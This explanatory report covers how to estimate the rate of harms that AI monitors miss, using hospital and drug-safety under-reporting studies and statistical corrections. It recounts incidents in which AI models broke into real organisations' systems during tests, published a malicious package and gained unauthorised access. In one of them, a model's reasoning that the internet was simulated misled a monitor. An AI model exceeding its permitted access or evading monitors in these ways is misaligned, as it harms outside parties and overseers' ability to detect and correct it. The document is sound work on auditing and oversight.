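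|---|---|---|
| Runs with many deletions that reviewers read | 200 of 400 | 38 of 400 |
| Severe losses found | 20 | 20 |
| Severe losses estimated by reweighting | 40 | 211 |
| Other runs that reviewers read | 480 of 9,600 | 480 of 9,600 |
| Minor losses found | 8 | 8 |
| Minor losses estimated by reweighting | 160 | 160 |
| Estimated total (true total: 200) | 200 | 371 |

In the first column, the company reviews a random half of the runs with many deletions and a random 5% of the rest. In the second, it reviews a random 5% of all runs, but customers often complain after a severe loss, so runs that cause one have a 50% chance of review.

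In both cases, the company finds the same 28 harms, detecting half of the severe losses and 5% of the minor ones. Reweighting recovers the true total in the first case because the number of deletions explains the whole link between severity and review. In the second case, the reweighted estimate is nearly double the true total. More than half of the 38 reviewed runs with many deletions caused a severe loss, and reweighting wrongly treats the 362 unreviewed ones as equally harmful.

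The company could fix the problem in the second column by recording which runs had drawn a complaint. The analyst could then count each of those runs once and reweight only the random reviews, which would bring the estimate back to about 200. Recording why each review took place can therefore make non-ignorable selection ignorable.

Without such a note, the analyst cannot tell which column applies. De Groot and colleagues point out that the recorded data cannot be used to test whether selection depended on unrecorded information. Stahlmann and colleagues agree that the reasons for the gaps cannot be deduced from the data. They suggest investigating how the gaps arose and drawing a diagram of what might influence both the outcome and the decision to check.

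De Groot and colleagues also recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions about the unrecorded influence. In the second column, the analyst could assume that a severe loss made a run five times as likely to be reviewed as a harmless run with the same log. The estimate of severe losses would then fall from 211 to 73. A factor of ten would give the correct figure of 40, and a factor of twenty would give 21. The range is wide, but choosing a single figure from it would require guessing how readily customers complain.

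### Why the share of correct flags is easier to estimate

A company can often estimate correctly what share of its flagged cases are harmful, even when it can't estimate the total rate. The total depends on two groups:

true rate = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged cases) + (share not flagged × harmful share of unflagged cases)

If an automatic monitor flagged 405 of the million interactions in the example, including all 81 recorded harms, reviewers who read all 405 would find harm in 20% of them. A random sample of the flagged interactions would give about the same figure. But another 919 harms are among the 999,595 interactions that the monitor did not flag. If nobody reads any of those, the second half of the formula is unknown, and reviewers would know only that the true rate is at least 81 per million.

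Selection in this example is ignorable because it depends only on the flag, which the log records. Reweighting still fails because the unflagged group has no reviewed interactions to weight. The correction worked in Alonzo's example because doctors had checked 83 of the 830 people who tested negative. An analyst therefore needs some checked cases in every group, as well as ignorable selection within each group.

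Even the 20% figure would be wrong if reviewers read only some of the flags and started with those that had drawn complaints. De Groot and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine, where estimates of the proportion of patients testing positive who are ill become biased if doctors also act on information other than the test result.

### Testing the assumption in hospitals

In the illustration, people detect 90% of severe harms and 5% of minor ones. Hospital researchers can test whether severity affects detection in this way by finding harms in patients' charts and then looking for the same harms in the hospital's incident reports.

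*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times...* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of detecting harm in 795 randomly chosen adult admissions to three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. In the first, trained reviewers searched each chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote, and investigated whether harm had occurred. Doctors then examined the findings. The other two methods were voluntary staff reports and an automatic screen of the diagnostic codes that hospitals assign at discharge. Together the three methods found 393 harms.

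| Severity | All harms found | In staff reports | Found by the automatic screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary harm needing treatment | 227 | 0 | 23 |
| Temporary harm needing a hospital stay or a longer one | 133 | 2 | 7 |
| Permanent harm | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm needing intervention to sustain life | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 393 | 4 | 35 |

Staff reports contained about 1% of the harms and none of the deaths. Classen and colleagues concluded that neither staff reports nor the automatic screen seemed better at detecting more severe events, but the data are too sparse to settle this. Staff reported 2 of the 33 harms that were permanent or worse and 2 of the 360 lesser ones. The difference in proportion is large, but it rests on four reports. The automatic screen found half of the deaths and about a tenth of the mildest harms.

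The three methods' counts add up to 393, so the table counts each harm under only one method. If chart reviewers and staff both found some of the harms, staff may have reported more than the four counted for them. They are unlikely to have reported many more, because a fuller review at one of the hospitals found that voluntary reports had identified none of the harmed patients.

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) ran a larger test with a national sample of patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Doctors had already identified 302 harms by reviewing the records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each harm.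 The hospitals answered for 293 harms, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

The hospitals had captured 2 of the 18 harms that caused death or permanent disability (11%), compared with 14% of the other 275. With only 18 such cases, the underlying proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. The capture rates for temporary harms and for all more serious harms also did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The hospitals may have failed to find some reports two years after the event, so the true capture rate could be somewhat higher, but it would have to be far higher to approach 90%.

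The type of harm affected reporting more clearly than its severity did. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related harms. Falls happen at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report them, while infections and blood clots develop gradually. The unreported harms included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. Hospital administrators attributed most of the omissions to staff not seeing the event as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect.

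Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported...*, 2011) reviewed 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 harms. They then looked for these harms in staff reports, informal and formal complaints from patients, and legal claims, and found 18 of them. They had expected severe harms to be reported more often because they are more visible. On a seven-point scale, the average severity was 5.33 for the reported harms and 4.49 for the others, but this difference could have been due to chance.

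The harms that patients reported had an average severity of 6.13, compared with 4.70 for those that staff reported. This difference was not statistically significant either, and the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting differences of the size it observed. Still, the figures suggest that severity may influence patient complaints more than it influences staff reports, which would matter for records of AI harms that rely on user complaints.

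A newer study found a higher capture rate but a similar result on severity. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, checked whether hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had captured harms found by an earlier record review. That review, in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, covered patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harms. Their systems had missed 49% of the harms and captured about 35%, and the answers left the remaining 16% unclear. The hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones.

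Some of the fall in missed harms from 86% to 49%, which TechTarget treats as an improvement, may come from counting more methods of detecting harm. Hospitals found many of the captured harms by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, which does not rely on staff deciding to file a report.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that severe harms nearly always come to light, but they are weaker evidence about minor harms. Classen and colleagues and HHS OIG both counted only harms that needed some treatment or additional care, so neither compared severe harms with minor ones. Chart review also misses any harm that nobody wrote in the chart. If minor harms are the most likely to be left out of the chart, these studies overstate how often people report them, and the real effect of severity is larger than the measured effect.

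The comparison with AI also depends on the kind of detector. Staff reports resemble users' complaints and engineers' incident tickets, because all of them require a person to recognise a harm and decide to report it. An automatic monitor is more like a screen of diagnostic codes, and the performance of either depends on what it checks for. At one hospital, the screen used in the main study identified only 5.8% of the patients who had suffered harm, while another that used many more codes identified 46.6%. The broader screen also wrongly flagged about 10% of unharmed patients, compared with 1.5% for the narrower one.

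### Adverse drug reactions

The evidence that severity affects reporting is stronger in drug safety, although the effect is uneven. Regulators rely on doctors and others to report suspected adverse drug reactions, and researchers can compare those reports with the reactions found by more intensive monitoring. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the share ranged from 82% to 98%.

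Five of the ten studies in general practice found evidence that doctors were more likely to report serious drug reactions. The median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for more serious ones, so doctors reported about 5% and 20%. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median share unreported was still 95% for serious reactions. Another 19 studies looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, and their median was 85%.

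A serious reaction in general practice was therefore about four times as likely to reach a regulator as the average reaction, but four out of five still went unreported. These figures are based on medians from studies with different methods, so they are not precise detection probabilities. Reporting also depends on who sees the harm. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that an earlier review found under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

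The next table applies these findings to the same 1,000 invented harms. The second and third rows use detection probabilities from medicine to show what difference they would make, not as estimates for AI.

| Assumption | Detection of minor, moderate and severe harms | Harms recorded | Severe harms recorded (true number: 10) | Severe share of the record (true share: 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 5%, 30%, 90% | 81 | 9 | 11.1% |
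| Reporting as in the 2012 hospital study | 14%, 14%, 14% | 140 | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| Reporting as in general practice | 5%, 5%, 20% | 51.5 | 2 | 3.9% |

All three records greatly understate the total number of harms. With the hospital figures, the record has the correct mix of severities but contains only about a seventh of the severe harms. With the general-practice figures, the record exaggerates the severe share and still misses 80% of severe harms. Finding that severe harms are over-represented therefore doesn't show that the record contains most of them.

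### When severe harms are harder to detect

Severity can also reduce the chance of detection, partly because of concealment. Someone using a chatbot to plan a serious crime has more to lose from discovery than someone using it to cheat on homework, and so has more reason to disguise the requests or spread them across several accounts. An AI agent may also hide its actions, or its written reasoning may mislead a monitor.

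Severe harm can leave the victim unable to report it. A person who has died or can no longer communicate depends on somebody else to notice and complain. In the Dutch study, patients' children were involved in about a quarter of the reports that matched a harm found in the records. People without close relatives may have nobody to report for them. The only other witness may be the institution responsible for the harm, as often happens in nursing homes. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay. Severe harm to dependent people therefore often goes unreported, but without a comparable figure for minor falls, we can't tell whether severity made reporting less likely.

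Harm may also go undetected because people attribute it to something else. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, hospitals said that 20% of the harms they missed in the newer study were difficult to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. In the study by Classen and colleagues, the patients who suffered harm were on average almost ten years older than the others and needed more intensive care. Similarly, relatives who already know that a user is depressed may not realize that a chatbot has made the depression worse.

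Fear of blame can discourage staff from reporting harms they recognise. *Viewpoint*, an article on patient safety in primary care, cites a study by Öhrn and colleagues of 113 Swedish malpractice claims that involved death or serious injury. Medical officers had reported only 20% of the cases to the national health authority.

*Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* notes that most voluntary reports in Japanese hospitals concern minor cases with little risk of a lawsuit. It suggests that staff may not expect positive feedback for reporting a serious outcome. But the large share of minor cases is weak evidence for this explanation, because minor harms would outnumber serious ones in most records even if staff reported serious ones more readily. In the original illustration, minor harms made up more than half of the record even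 though severe harms were eighteen times as likely to be detected.

A single detection probability for severe harms can therefore average over very different cases. Suppose that five of the ten severe harms in the illustration were accidents, each with a 90% chance of detection, and five were concealed misuse, each with a 10% chance. On average the company would record five harms, 4.5 of them accidents. An analyst who assumed 90% detection for all severe harms would estimate 5.6 instead of ten, and would attribute about a tenth of them to misuse instead of half.

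## Reviewing records that no monitor flagged

The most direct way to find out what a monitor misses is to read cases it did not flag. In the earlier illustration of a million interactions, the monitor missed 919 of the 1,000 harms, and reviewers who read only its 405 flagged cases would find none of those 919.

Engineers who improve a monitor by studying its flags also can't see the harms it misses. They can find and reduce its false alarms, so a larger share of its flags will be correct. But if the stricter monitor misses 20 more harms than before, the log will show only a fall in confirmed harms, which looks like an improvement in safety.

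Prostate cancer researchers found missed tumours by recommending a biopsy even to men with normal test results. The equivalent for AI is to audit a random sample of cases, including those that nothing flagged.

### Designing a random audit

An audit needs a full list of the cases in the period, including runs that crashed, runs on a contractor's machines and runs that staff started for their own use. A case missing from the list cannot enter the sample, and reweighting cannot restore it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 report of the same name. An employee whose AI use was outside the company's monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff discovered and stopped the agent because it had deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. They might not have noticed an agent that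 did something less disruptive.

The auditor then divides the list into groups and samples records from each at a known rate. Groups with weak warning signs should have a higher rate. These signs might include a monitor score just below the threshold, a user who rephrased one question many times, or an agent that opened files outside its own folder. The table applies this method to the million interactions, using invented numbers.

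| Group | Interactions | Harms in the group | Share reviewed | Interactions reviewed | Harms found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 405 | 81 | All | 405 | 81 |
| Not flagged, weak warning sign | 20,000 | 800 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Not flagged, no warning sign | 979,595 | 119 | 1 in 200 | 4,898 | 0.6 |

Reviewers read 6,898 unflagged interactions and find about 80 harms that the monitor missed, enough to show what kinds of harm it overlooks. A sample of the same size drawn at a single rate from all the unflagged interactions would have contained about six. The auditor must record the sampling rates, because each harm found in the middle group represents 10 harms and each one found in the last group represents 200.

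The auditor doesn't know in advance whether the warning signs are good. If they are poor, most of the missed harms could be in the last group, and nobody would know without a sample from it. A company may be tempted to skip this group because it takes the most work and will probably yield nothing.

Anthropic already samples its staff's use of Claude at fixed rates. In passages thezvi quotes, one automated monitor covers 25% of the traffic from common coding tools in which an agent might take an impactful action. Other rates are 5% for some traffic with signs of tool use, 0.2% for other internal traffic with such signs, and 0.02% for all traffic, although Anthropic says this last coverage is inconsistent.

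This sampling reduces the cost of monitoring. Automated monitors check the sampled cases, and researchers then read about 50 agent runs a week from among those that look most concerning. To measure what the monitors miss, the researchers would also need to read some runs that the monitors had passed.

Later filtering can also lose harms. Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that removes false alarms. According to thezvi, it cuts them by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most of the correct flags. Thezvi considers this tolerable if the losses are more or less random, since enough flags would remain to reveal a problem, but dangerous if the filter regularly discards the same kind of misbehaviour. An auditor can check which is happening by sampling the discarded flags as a separate group.

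Reviewers should not know which group a case came from, for the reason Pavlou and colleagues give about readers who know a test result. The opposite error is also possible, because a reviewer who knows that a batch contains only unflagged cases will expect to find nothing and may skim. The auditor can mix all the groups in one queue and remove monitor scores, complaints and earlier verdicts from the files.

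Human verdicts also need checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks used to train its models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A second person could independently review some of the dismissed flags to estimate how often this happens.

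Finally, the auditor should set the severity scale before anyone reads a case. Reviewers who set it afterwards can unintentionally place the threshold just above whatever they found.

### Anthropic's search for undetected break-ins

Anthropic's 2026 reviews of its own test records show how much a review's findings depend on its list of cases. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records of cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

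In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

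The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

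Nobody had connected any of this to Anthropic. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not detected the activity. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the package in about an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic to the incident. In Mengesha and colleagues' terms, the package passed the detection filter but failed at attribution.

Anthropic's usual checks had not found the incidents either. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. If Anthropic had sampled 5% of transcripts (an invented figure), it would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and the automated reviewer would still have had to detect the attack.

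In a letter of August 10, Representative Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic on what basis it could give an assurance that "no comparable incident remains undiscovered". Anthropic replied on August 24, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a second letter, dated September 2. Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

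Casar also objected that the earliest of the three, in April, had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The dates support this criticism, since the review began only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic had partly conceded the point on August 31, when it wrote that its earlier work on containment and monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

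In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. To save time, the July review had used an AI agent to search for transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, but it missed a set of them. Staff came across these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. In one transcript, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system, collected more passwords and read one person's private information.

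This incident had gone undetected for about seven months. Neither a more careful reading nor a random sample of the 141,006 runs would have found it, because those runs did not include the transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of agents that other agents had started. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

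Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the method. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a scan that detects only 47% of them would have a 5% chance of finding all four. The sample was not random, because earlier searches had already found these incidents, and that may mean they are easier to find than others.

Anthropic also does not say how many milder cases the scan turned up or what threshold of severity it used. The company did find milder cases in a separate check of recent internal tests, described on August 31. In those cases, models had used various faults in its isolated test environments without compromising any system outside them.

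Anthropic does not mention drawing a random sample from the roughly 471.8 million transcripts that the initial scan did not flag, or from those that Claude reviewed and cleared. In the same publication, the company did use weighted sampling to estimate how often models in training excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. It graded a sample of training episodes from each family of tasks and weighted the results by the size of the family. For Mythos 5, the estimate was about 0.025% of all episodes. A similar design would have suited the unflagged transcripts.

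### What a sample with no harms can show

Suppose Anthropic had drawn 10,000 of the 471.8 million unflagged transcripts at random, and careful reviewers had read them all and found no harm. That result would be reassuring, but a large number of the unflagged transcripts could still be harmful.

If a share p of the transcripts is harmful, the probability that n random draws include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true share were above 3/n, the chance of drawing a sample with no harms would be less than 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit.

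For 10,000 transcripts the limit is 0.03%, but 0.03% of 471.8 million is about 140,000. The table shows the results for hypothetical audits of several sizes.

| Unflagged transcripts read, none harmful | Upper limit on the harmful share | Upper limit on the number harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 141,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 14,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | About 1,400 |
| 9,200,000 | 0.00003% | About 150 |

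These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, because reviewers would also find no harms in the sample if no transcripts were harmful. The upper limit on the number of harmful transcripts is three times the number of transcripts that each sampled one represents. With 10,000 draws, each sampled transcript represents 47,180, so the limit is 141,540.

The calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every harm they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 283,000. If they recognise every harm but find one harmful transcript instead of none, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by n, or 224,000. Reading enough transcripts to lower the limit would also be slow. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and some contained around 2,000 actions.

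Random sampling is even less suited to finding the incidents themselves. Anthropic's scan found all four incidents, which involved seven runs. If each run is one transcript, a random draw of 10,000 from all 481 million transcripts had about a 1 in 6,900 chance of including any of the seven.

### When a targeted filter is better evidence

If a harm always leaves a particular trace, filtering for that trace can rule out far more cases than a random sample can. For example, a hospital looking for surgical instruments left inside patients can ignore everyone who has never had an operation.

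Anthropic's initial scan used the same logic. A model cannot attack a system on the internet without connecting to it, and a connection normally leaves a network or web address in the transcript. If every connection leaves one, the 471.8 million unflagged transcripts contain no such attacks, and the limit of 141,500 from the hypothetical sample is irrelevant to this kind of harm.

The argument depends on the transcript being complete. An agent might write a script that contacts an outside system without printing the address, or might pass the task to another agent whose log is stored elsewhere. Anthropic reduced the second risk by including these helper agents' logs. Network logs would provide a further check because they can record connections that don't appear in a transcript. In the September letter, Casar asked whether Anthropic or Irregular had collected network logs and who was responsible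 for reviewing them.

The filter also supports conclusions only about harm that leaves the trace. A transcript with no web address in it could still contain a falsified test result or an attempt to disable a monitor on an internal system. To estimate how often these happen, a company would need a different filter or a random sample.

Claude's review of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts is probably the weaker part of the search. Detecting an address is mechanical, but deciding whether an agent was authorised to contact it takes judgement, and nearly all of the 9.2 million were presumably harmless. A random audit would be most useful among the transcripts that Claude cleared. If reviewers checked 10,000 of these and found no harm, the upper limit would be about 2,760 harmful transcripts. The same result from 10,000 of the 471.8 million transcripts that the initial scan did not flag would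 give a limit of about 141,500. Reviewers could narrow the estimate further by oversampling cybersecurity tests, where all four incidents occurred. They could also check a small sample of the 471.8 million for addresses that the initial scan missed.

Traces are less reliable when a person tries to hide something. An agent has to connect to a machine to attack it, but a user who wants help with a weapon can describe the task in innocent terms. A filter for dangerous words would miss that request, so finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that no such requests were made.

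### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

An audit also depends on the person or model that reviews the sampled cases. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check stored transcripts, would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerned the company most.

Mythos 5 spent much of its run trying to obtain an email address, a phone number and money so that it could open a PyPI account. Throughout its written reasoning, it described the internet as a simulation, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic gave the monitor the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

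This is non-ignorable selection. The mistaken reasoning that accompanied the harm also made it less likely to be detected, so reweighting the flagged cases could not correct for the missed ones.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, because reasoning can also help a monitor detect harm. In the incident involving the research model, the monitor flagged the run because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and had written that down in its reasoning. The instructions, actions and results did not trigger a flag, perhaps because they did not make clear that any harm had occurred. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack.

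An auditor could run the monitor on each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and oversample the transcripts on which the two results disagree. Such a filter would have picked out both the Mythos 5 and the research-model incidents.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests how a reviewer might avoid the same mistake. The company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Human reviewers may be less suggestible, but they could take a similar precaution by recording a severity based on the actions and results before reading the model's explanation.

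The problem also affects how much can be concluded from the search of 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged, and Anthropic does not say whether Claude saw the models' reasoning. Claude did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so it was not misled in that case, but it might have missed an unknown incident with equally persuasive reasoning.

### A setting that switched off the log

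Monitors cannot flag traffic that never reaches them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes such a gap, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers it in detail. Anthropic uses automatic classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

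The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". For eleven months, a count of flags from these platforms would have been zero, the same as if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

Anthropic could repair the record because the raw transcripts had survived. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 safeguard-testing transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

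The random draw was a sensible way to save effort, but 30 transcripts is a small sample. If the 30 came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had marked, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10%, or about 38 transcripts with concerning misuse. The Next Web does not report that anyone read a random sample of the transcripts Sonnet 5 had passed, which is where a carefully disguised request would be found.

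Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, just as the July search had left out some transcripts.

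Two changes to record-keeping would make such gaps easier to find. Blocking and logging should have separate controls, so that staff who need an unblocked model for legitimate work still leave a record of what they did. The company should also compare the number of exchanges its models handle each day with the number its classifiers checked. It can get the first number from billing or server records. A platform with hundreds of thousands of exchanges a day and no classifier results would then stand out without anyone having to read conversations.

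## Correcting the harm rate with the reviewed sample

A random audit produces verdicts on a few thousand cases, and the analyst uses them to estimate the harm rate across all cases. The calculation is the one Begg and Greenes devised in 1983 to correct estimates of a medical test's accuracy. For each flag group, the analyst needs to know how many cases there are, how many were reviewed and how many of those reviewed were harmful.

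### The correction in words and symbols

The analyst treats flagged and unflagged cases separately. For each group, the analyst uses the share of reviewed cases that were harmful to estimate the share in the whole group, then multiplies that estimate by the group's size to estimate the number of harms. Adding the two numbers gives the estimated total.

Let N₁ be the number of flagged cases, n₁ the number of them that reviewers read and h₁ the number they found harmful. Let N₀, n₀ and h₀ be the same quantities for unflagged cases. Then:

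estimated harms = N₁ × (h₁ ÷ n₁) + N₀ × (h₀ ÷ n₀)

Dividing the sum of the two terms by N₁ + N₀ gives the harm rate. Dividing the first term by the sum of the two terms gives the monitor's sensitivity. Alonzo derives this result from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of harm given a flag into the probability of a flag given harm. An audit that oversamples flagged cases directly measures only the probability of harm given a flag.

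In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, a monitor flags 10,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read a random sample from each group.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Found harmful | Harmful share | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 305 | | 3,990 |

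The estimated harm rate is about 0.4%. The monitor flagged 300 of the 305 confirmed harms, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 98%, but its corrected sensitivity is only 75% (3,000 of 3,990).

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer. Each flagged conversation had a 1 in 10 chance of review, so each reviewed one counts as 10, while each reviewed unflagged conversation counts as 198 because its chance was 1 in 198. The total is 300 × 10 + 5 × 198 = 3,990. The two methods agree because h₁ × (N₁ ÷ n₁) = N₁ × (h₁ ÷ n₁).

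The two methods can give different estimates when the chance of review depends on many recorded variables. The first method then needs a statistical model of which cases are harmful, and the second needs a model of which cases reviewers read. Alonzo describes "doubly robust" estimators that use both models and need only one of them to be correct. A company that sets its own sampling rates knows every case's chance of review and doesn't need to model it.

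Medical researchers use the same correction for software that searches hospital records for patients with a particular condition. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers check 50 charts from each group and confirm the condition in 49 flagged patients and 3 unflagged ones. The algorithm's sensitivity appears to be 94% in the reviewed sample, but it falls to 62% when the results are scaled up to the full size of each group. The scaled counts imply that 158 patients, or 14.4%, have the condition. The paper lists the prevalence as 9.1%, which is the share of patients that the algorithm flagged.

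Pinterest uses inverse-probability weights every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The system gives items with many views or a high risk score a higher chance of review (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

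Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimates less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues let the score dominate the selection until a fifth of the sampled items were violations. The range of estimates became 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use of the score, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights. They also found that the corrected rates at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so those reports would have been a poor substitute for sampling.

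### Why five conversations dominate the uncertainty

The 990 unflagged harms in the illustration are extrapolated from five conversations. If reviewers find five harms in a random sample, the expected number in a sample of that size could plausibly be from 1.6 to 11.7. Multiplying both limits by 198 gives a 95% range of about 320 to 2,310 unflagged harms. The range for flagged harms is much narrower, about 2,700 to 3,300. The uncertainty about unflagged harms alone means the monitor's sensitivity could be between 56% and 90%.

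Extra reviews therefore improve the estimate most when they come from the unflagged group. Reading 9,000 more unflagged conversations would reduce the standard error of the total, a measure of its typical chance error, by more than a third, while reading the remaining 9,000 flagged ones would reduce it by only about 5%.

This weakness is well known in screening for disease, where few people with a normal result have the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, tested the correction on a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, each with a test result on a continuous scale. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher result than a randomly chosen healthy one. A test no better than chance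 has an AUC of 0.5, and they set the true value at 0.750.

About 10% of the people then had their true status checked. The chance of being checked rose from 0.6% for people in the lowest tenth of test results to 34% for those in the highest tenth. Because that chance depended only on the test result, selection was ignorable and the correction's main assumption held.

Even so, five repetitions on the same data gave corrected AUCs from 0.550 to 0.852, even though the number of ill people found among those with below-median results ranged only from zero to four. Cronin and Vickers then repeated the whole simulation 2,000 times for each of several ways of choosing whom to check.

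| People checked | Who they were | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | Share of 95% intervals containing the true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Everyone | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly people with high results | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 60% | Mostly people with high results | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | Spread fairly evenly | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the lowest four tenths | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

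The average corrected AUC in the second row was 0.758, so the correction removed nearly all the bias. But a real study is done only once, and its result could be far from the average. The last two rows show that checking more people doesn't help if nearly all of them have high results. An AI company has the same problem if it reviews most of its flagged conversations and almost none of the others.

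Cronin and Vickers also examined the study by Punglia and colleagues, which corrected PSA results for verification bias and reported an AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one more cancer among the roughly 2,300 men with a PSA below 0.9 would have lowered the AUC to 0.78. Data from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial suggest that this group contained well over 100 cancers.

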